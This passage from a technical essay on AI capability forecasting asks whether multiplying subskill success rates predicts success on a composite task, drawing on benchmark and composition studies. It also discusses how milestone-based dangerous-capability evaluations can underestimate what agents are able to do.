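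The contrast is just as large in log-compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that capability grows roughly in proportion to log-compute within three families of Llama models. The average rate across the families is very roughly 9 ECI points per order of magnitude of compute, so the rise from 20% to 80% would take about 1.4 orders of magnitude on ARC-AGI and 3.8 on WeirdML. The estimates for the three families differ enough that either number could be off by a third or more.

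Slope does not increase steadily with difficulty across three mathematics benchmarks, according to a crude comparison of Epoch AI's published scores for one weaker and one stronger model on each.

| Benchmark, from easiest to hardest | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in ECI | Approximate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | Llama 2 7B, 17% | GPT-4, 92% | 27 points | 0.15 |
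| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | GPT-4o, 6% | GPT-5, 87% | 21 points | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (advanced problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% | GPT-5, 25% | 20 points | 0.17 |

The middle benchmark is the steepest. The FrontierMath estimate is the least reliable because it starts from a score of 1%, and Epoch AI has since found errors in 43% of the problems in that version. Rescaling the scores so that 57% counts as a perfect score raises the slope to about 0.19, which is still below the slope for the competition problems. Other pairs of models would give somewhat different slopes, and three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

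Even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to k. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty, and a wide range of difficulty can make the curve shallow even if every question needs fifty subskills. They also warn that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

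The index also can't show whether a curve has the lopsided shape of a composite task, because its formula makes every benchmark curve symmetrical. The capability scale itself depends on that assumption. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. More broadly, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing for which the standard methods were built.

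A better comparison would use questions of one type and vary only the number of steps, as Wang and colleagues did with their invented algebras. We could then attribute the difference between the curves to k with much more confidence, because the subskills would be the same in every group.

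## Checking whether the product is a fair approximation

Multiplying the subskills' success rates rests on an assumption that a researcher can test, as long as a model can attempt the parts of the task separately. The test needs a few hundred attempts at each part and at the whole:

1. List everything that has to go right, including passing results from one part to the next.
2. Measure the model's success rate on each subskill under the conditions that the whole task creates, with the same tools, instructions and length of input.
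3. Multiply the rates for each task, then average the products over the tasks.
4. Measure how often the same model completes the whole task, and compare.
5. Repeat with models trained on different amounts of compute.

How researchers measure each part determines what the comparison can show. If a task has a fixed order and they measure each part's success rate only on attempts where the model got every earlier part right, the product of those rates exactly equals the success rate for the whole task, however strongly the parts depend on each other. The product is an approximation when researchers measure a part in isolation, with a short prompt and a clean starting point, and assume that its success rate is the same within the full task.

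Averaging subskill success rates across tasks before multiplying them creates a gap between the product and the actual success rate, even if the subskills are independent within every task. Suppose half the tasks have five easy subskills, at 99% each, and the other half have five hard ones, at 81% each. The average rate is 90%, and its fifth power is 59%. But the model completes 95% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, or 65% overall.

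Sampling error limits how small a gap the test can detect. With five subskills at 90%, and 200 attempts at each subskill and at the composite task, the difference between the product and the measured success rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. A gap therefore has to reach about nine points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Detecting a three-point gap takes about 2,000 attempts at each subskill and at the composite task.

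Repeating the test at several scales matters because a forecast depends on how the gap between the measured success rate and the product changes with compute. If the measured rate is always the square of the product, the task behaves as if it required twice as many subskills, and a forecaster can correct for that. If the measured rate starts below the product and catches up as models grow, the real curve rises later and more steeply than the product predicts.

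### Limits that hold under any dependence

Some limits apply however the subskills' successes and failures are related. If qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ is the failure rate of subskill i, then

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, … pₖ

The upper limit holds because the task can't succeed more often than its least reliable subskill. The lower limit holds because the task fails only when some subskill fails, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the subskills' separate chances of failure. If the calculated lower limit is negative, it is replaced with zero. The first row of the table shows the driving test with five manoeuvres.

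| Subskills | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 at 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 10 at 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 20 at 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

When the subskills are reliable, the product lies just above the lower limit, so dependence can raise success far above the product but can lower it only slightly. Dependence also affects the delay, which is the distance from a single subskill's midpoint to the composite curve's midpoint. With ten equal logistic subskills of width s, the product gives a delay of 2.63 s, but the delay can be anywhere from 0 to 2.94 s. For any number of subskills, dependence can remove the delay entirely but cannot lengthen it by more than 0.33 s.

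The limits also help to diagnose a failed test. If a model completes the whole task less often than the lower limit allows, correlated failures can't be the reason. Either the model performs the subskills worse inside the task than in isolation, or the list of subskills is incomplete. If it completes the task more often than the upper limit allows, either it can complete the task without its weakest subskill or it performs that subskill better in context.

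### How small errors grow

Overstating each of 20 success rates by 2% overstates their product by 49%, since 1.02²⁰ = 1.49. For example, if 20 subskills each have a true success rate of 95%, their product is 36%, but measuring each at 96.9% gives 53%. It is easy to overstate every subskill this way, because isolated tests tend to have shorter inputs and cleaner starting points than the real task.

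Random errors partly cancel. If each of the 20 measurements is off by about 2% in a random direction, the product is typically off by only 9%.

The same 49% error affects a forecast date less. With 20 equal logistic subskills, it makes the predicted midpoint about 0.46 s too early. In the two-decade example, that is three to four months at the recent growth rate of frontier training compute. The product can therefore be a poor estimate of today's success rate but still be useful for predicting roughly when a later model will succeed.

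### How each departure moves the curve

The table shows how far several departures from the product rule would move the midpoint for ten equal logistic subskills.

| Departure | Composite midpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 2.63 s |
| Half of each subskill's failures come from one shared cause | 2.03 s |
| The model can retry the whole task once | 2.04 s |
| The model can retry each failed step once | 1.05 s |
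| Each subskill fails twice as often inside the task | 3.36 s |
| The task also requires a combining skill with the same curve | 2.73 s |
| The task also requires a combining skill that matures 4 s later | 4.29 s |

A shared cause of failure moves the curve to the left of the one the product gives, because the product counts the same failure once for each part. Suppose a model misreads the question 5% of the time, which ruins all five parts, and otherwise succeeds at each part 94.7% of the time. Each part then has a measured success rate of 90%, and the product of the five rates is 59%, but the model completes the task 72% of the time.

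Retries help much more if the model keeps its progress. The table assumes that the model notices each failure and that a second try is independent of the first, which is optimistic for current models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives simple formulas for an agent that can make B attempts at single steps in a k-step task, where each step has a very small probability p of success. The chance of finishing is about B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and about (Bp)^k/k! if it keeps the steps it has passed. With four steps, a one-in-1,000 chance at each and 100 attempts, keeping progress makes success about 40,000 times as likely.

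An alternative route also moves the curve to the left. Having two independent routes, each with ten subskills, has the same effect as one retry of the whole task. A route that avoids the subskill learned last can move the curve much further, because that subskill may have caused nearly all of the delay.

Interference means that using one subskill makes another less reliable. If it doubles every failure rate, making up for it takes about as much extra compute as making up for twice as many subskills. Interference that doesn't fade with scale limits how reliable the subskills can get, however much compute is added.

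A combining skill is one more factor in the product. It has little effect on the curve if it improves along with the other subskills, but it can largely determine the curve's shape if it improves later than they do.

### Correlation and equality

Wang and colleagues' invented algebras come close to the ideal conditions for the product rule because the researchers knew every step and could score it. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four algebras, including a coded number line and a Rubik's cube, with 50 chains of each length from two to five operations in each algebra. Models with a higher product usually completed more chains, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

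A correlation between the product and the actual completion rate doesn't show that the two are equal. If models completed chains exactly half as often as the product predicted, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Adding a step lowers the product and makes the chain harder to complete, so even a wrong formula could correlate well. Some of the untrained Llama and Gemma models clustered near zero on both measures, where agreement is little evidence that success rates multiply. A stronger test would report the average gap between the product and the completion rate for each chain length.

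The training result is better evidence that improving single steps can be enough. Before training, models failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After practicing only single operations, they solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. However, training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at operations they had already mastered, so a task that needs one of those operations could become harder even as the average subskill improves.

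*R-Horizon* (2025) compares the product directly with the actual success rate. The paper chains existing problems by replacing a number in each problem after the first with one that the model must compute from the previous answer. A model succeeds only if it gets every answer in the chain right. The paper tests 25 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and predicts each chain's success rate by multiplying the pass rates of its problems.

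The table uses the reported averages for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. R1-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The product is the average single-problem success rate raised to the power of the chain's length, which only approximates multiplying together each problem's success rate.

| Model and problems | Chain length | One problem | Product | Lower limit | Measured |
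|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 5 | 93.7% | 72% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 5 | 92.3% | 67% | 61.5% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 5 | 87.3% | 51% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 8 | 93.6% | 59% | 48.8% | 11.8% |
| The same model after practice on chains of four | 8 | 94.6% | 64% | 56.8% | 50.6% |

In the first row, the measured rate is close to the product. In the others, it falls below the lower limit that holds however success on one problem depends on success on the others. If the chained problems were about as hard as the separate ones, the models must have done worse on individual problems inside the chain. Applying the formula k = ln P / ln p to these results would give ten problems for DeepSeek-R1's chains of five, and fifteen for Qwen3's chains of five from AIME 2025.

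Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes within a problem, and these became much more common as chains grew. Few came from carrying a number from one problem to the next. Models also spent more of their reasoning on the early problems, rarely rechecked earlier answers, and often stopped before finishing the chain.

Training on single problems did not fix this. It raised R1-Qwen-7B's success on single MATH500 problems from 93.6% to 95.6%, but success on chains of eight fell from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four raised success on chains of eight to 50.6%. Managing a long chain therefore seems to be a separate subskill that training on single problems may not improve. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones, so the gap may narrow with scale.

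Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested whether success rates multiply when two problems are unrelated. They paired MATH500 questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, and asked ten models to answer both in order. If a model's success rates on the two questions are 0.8 and 0.7, the product rule predicts that it gets both right 56% of the time. For each of 250 pairs, the researchers measured the absolute gap between the logarithm of the pair's success rate and the predicted value, which is the sum of the logarithms of the two separate rates. They divided the total of these gaps by the total absolute value of the predictions. A score of 0 would mean exact multiplication, and the models scored between 0.69 and 2.37.

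Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail the test, but much of the gap could be noise. They sampled only eight answers per question, so each measured rate is a multiple of one-eighth. If every question had a true success rate of 90% and the pairs multiplied exactly, sampling error alone would give a score of about 0.9, and four of the ten models scored lower than that. The absolute values also don't show whether models did better or worse than the product.

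The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score of 2.37 is harder to explain by noise. The score fell to 0.69 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct answers in which the reasoning for a pair was about as long as the reasoning for its two questions combined. As with *R-Horizon*, some of the departure from the product came from behavior that training could change.

### Skills that work only apart

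The largest gap appears in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which tests skills that a model learned separately. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned input vectors that makes an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation. Six of the skills edit strings of digits. For example, one moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The researchers tested 27 ordered pairs of these skills on four small models, with three trained versions of each skill.

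The products of the single-skill success rates averaged between 88.5% and 100%, depending on the model. When a model had to apply both skills in one call, average success was between 1.1% and 6.8%, far below the lowest rate possible under any dependence between the two skills. When the researchers ran the first skill alone and gave its output to the model in a second call, success rose to between 88.2% and 100%.

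The individual skills were therefore adequate, but combining them failed. Even inserting 20 empty positions between a skill and its input was enough to suppress most of the skills. Each new skill combined almost perfectly with operations it had been trained with. On two models, the researchers also trained skills alongside particular versions of their partner operations, which brought median success to 98.0% and 95.3%. Replacing those partners with separately trained versions of the same operations cut median success to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement worked at least 90% of the time alone.

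This is strong evidence against assuming that subskills measured in isolation will combine. It is weaker evidence about ordinary abilities, which a model learns together from the same text. Soft prompts are an unusual way to add a skill, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. The success of two separate calls also supports the product rule when the model writes out the result of each step and starts the next one afresh.

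### An accuracy cliff

A task that repeats one simple operation avoids the problem of listing different skills. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on replacing letters, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of quantum operators. Success stayed nearly perfect for short outputs and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The researchers rejected an exponential decline for all 19 combinations of model and task.

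They describe the cliff with the formula

P = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which each added step raises the error rate of every step. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. With illustrative values of β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, success is 95% at 20 steps, 58% at 50 and 2% at 80. With α = 1, it would still be 92% at 80. Three other formulas for the cliff fit about as well, so the data establish the collapse but not its exact shape.

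The result rules out predicting success on the whole task by raising one step's short-task success rate to the power N. It doesn't show that errors at different steps depend on each other, although the researchers interpret it that way. If longer outputs make every step less reliable, the errors can still be independent at any given length, and multiplying rates measured at that length would predict overall success. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so those steps need to be measured at full length too.

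A cliff of this kind would make the delay grow faster with k. If more compute reduces β₀ but does not change α, each extra step adds ln α to the delay on top of the usual logarithmic amount. With logistic steps and α = 1.05, going from 20 steps to 40 would add about 1.7 s instead of 0.7 s. For long enough tasks, the delay would grow almost in proportion to k.

In the same experiments, the researchers put ten problems in each prompt, and the model tended to get problems in the same reply right or wrong together. On the quantum-operator task, the variance between replies was about five times what independent problems would give, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between problems in the same reply. If a task required all ten answers to be right, multiplying their average success rates would therefore understate how often the model succeeded.

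### Milestones in agent tests

Safety researchers use the product rule to estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly. If a task has three stages and an agent passes each one 10% of the time, 300 complete runs have a 74% chance of producing no successes. With 100 runs of each stage, the product estimates the true rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of about 50% of that rate. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, with milestones marking the end of each stage.

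In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the approximation on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. Agents based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from states the agent had reached in successful attempts at earlier ones.

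When success required the agent to submit every intermediate answer in the planned order, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks, as the chain of conditional probabilities predicts. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success. This was because the agents found routes that skipped or rearranged the milestones, even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks. Less sequential tasks, such as fixing several bugs in a large program, allow many more routes.

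Retries can make a low estimate even less reassuring. In DeepMind's tests, two Gemini 1.0 models attempted each of the four milestones of one task ten times and never passed any of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to put an upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task, with 97.5% confidence, assuming that success rates from the prepared starting states are at least as high as in real use. The chance stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only for up to ten if the agent keeps its progress.

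### When to trust the product

The product is a good approximation when the subskills' failure rates add up to less than about 10%. The whole task then succeeds more than about 90% of the time, however the failures are correlated, so the product is off by less than about ten percentage points. This holds only if the list of subskills is complete and their failure rates were measured within the task. At lower success rates, the product works best when each step writes out a result that the next step can use without the rest of the history, and when the agent can't retry a step or take another route.

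The product is good enough for predicting dates when the gap between it and the measured success rate is moderate and changes predictably with scale. If the true success rate is the square of the product, a forecast for ten logistic subskills will be about 0.7 s too early, or between five and six months in the two-decade example. This error is often smaller than the uncertainty about compute growth. But none of these experiments compares the product with the measured success rate across a series of models that differ only in training compute, so whether the gap changes predictably remains largely untested.

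The product is likely to be too high when researchers take success rates from short, isolated tests and apply them to a long task in a single context. For skills that the model has never used together, it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For an agent that can notice its mistakes, keep its progress and choose its own route, the product tends to be too low. A low product is therefore weak evidence that such an agent can't complete a dangerous task.
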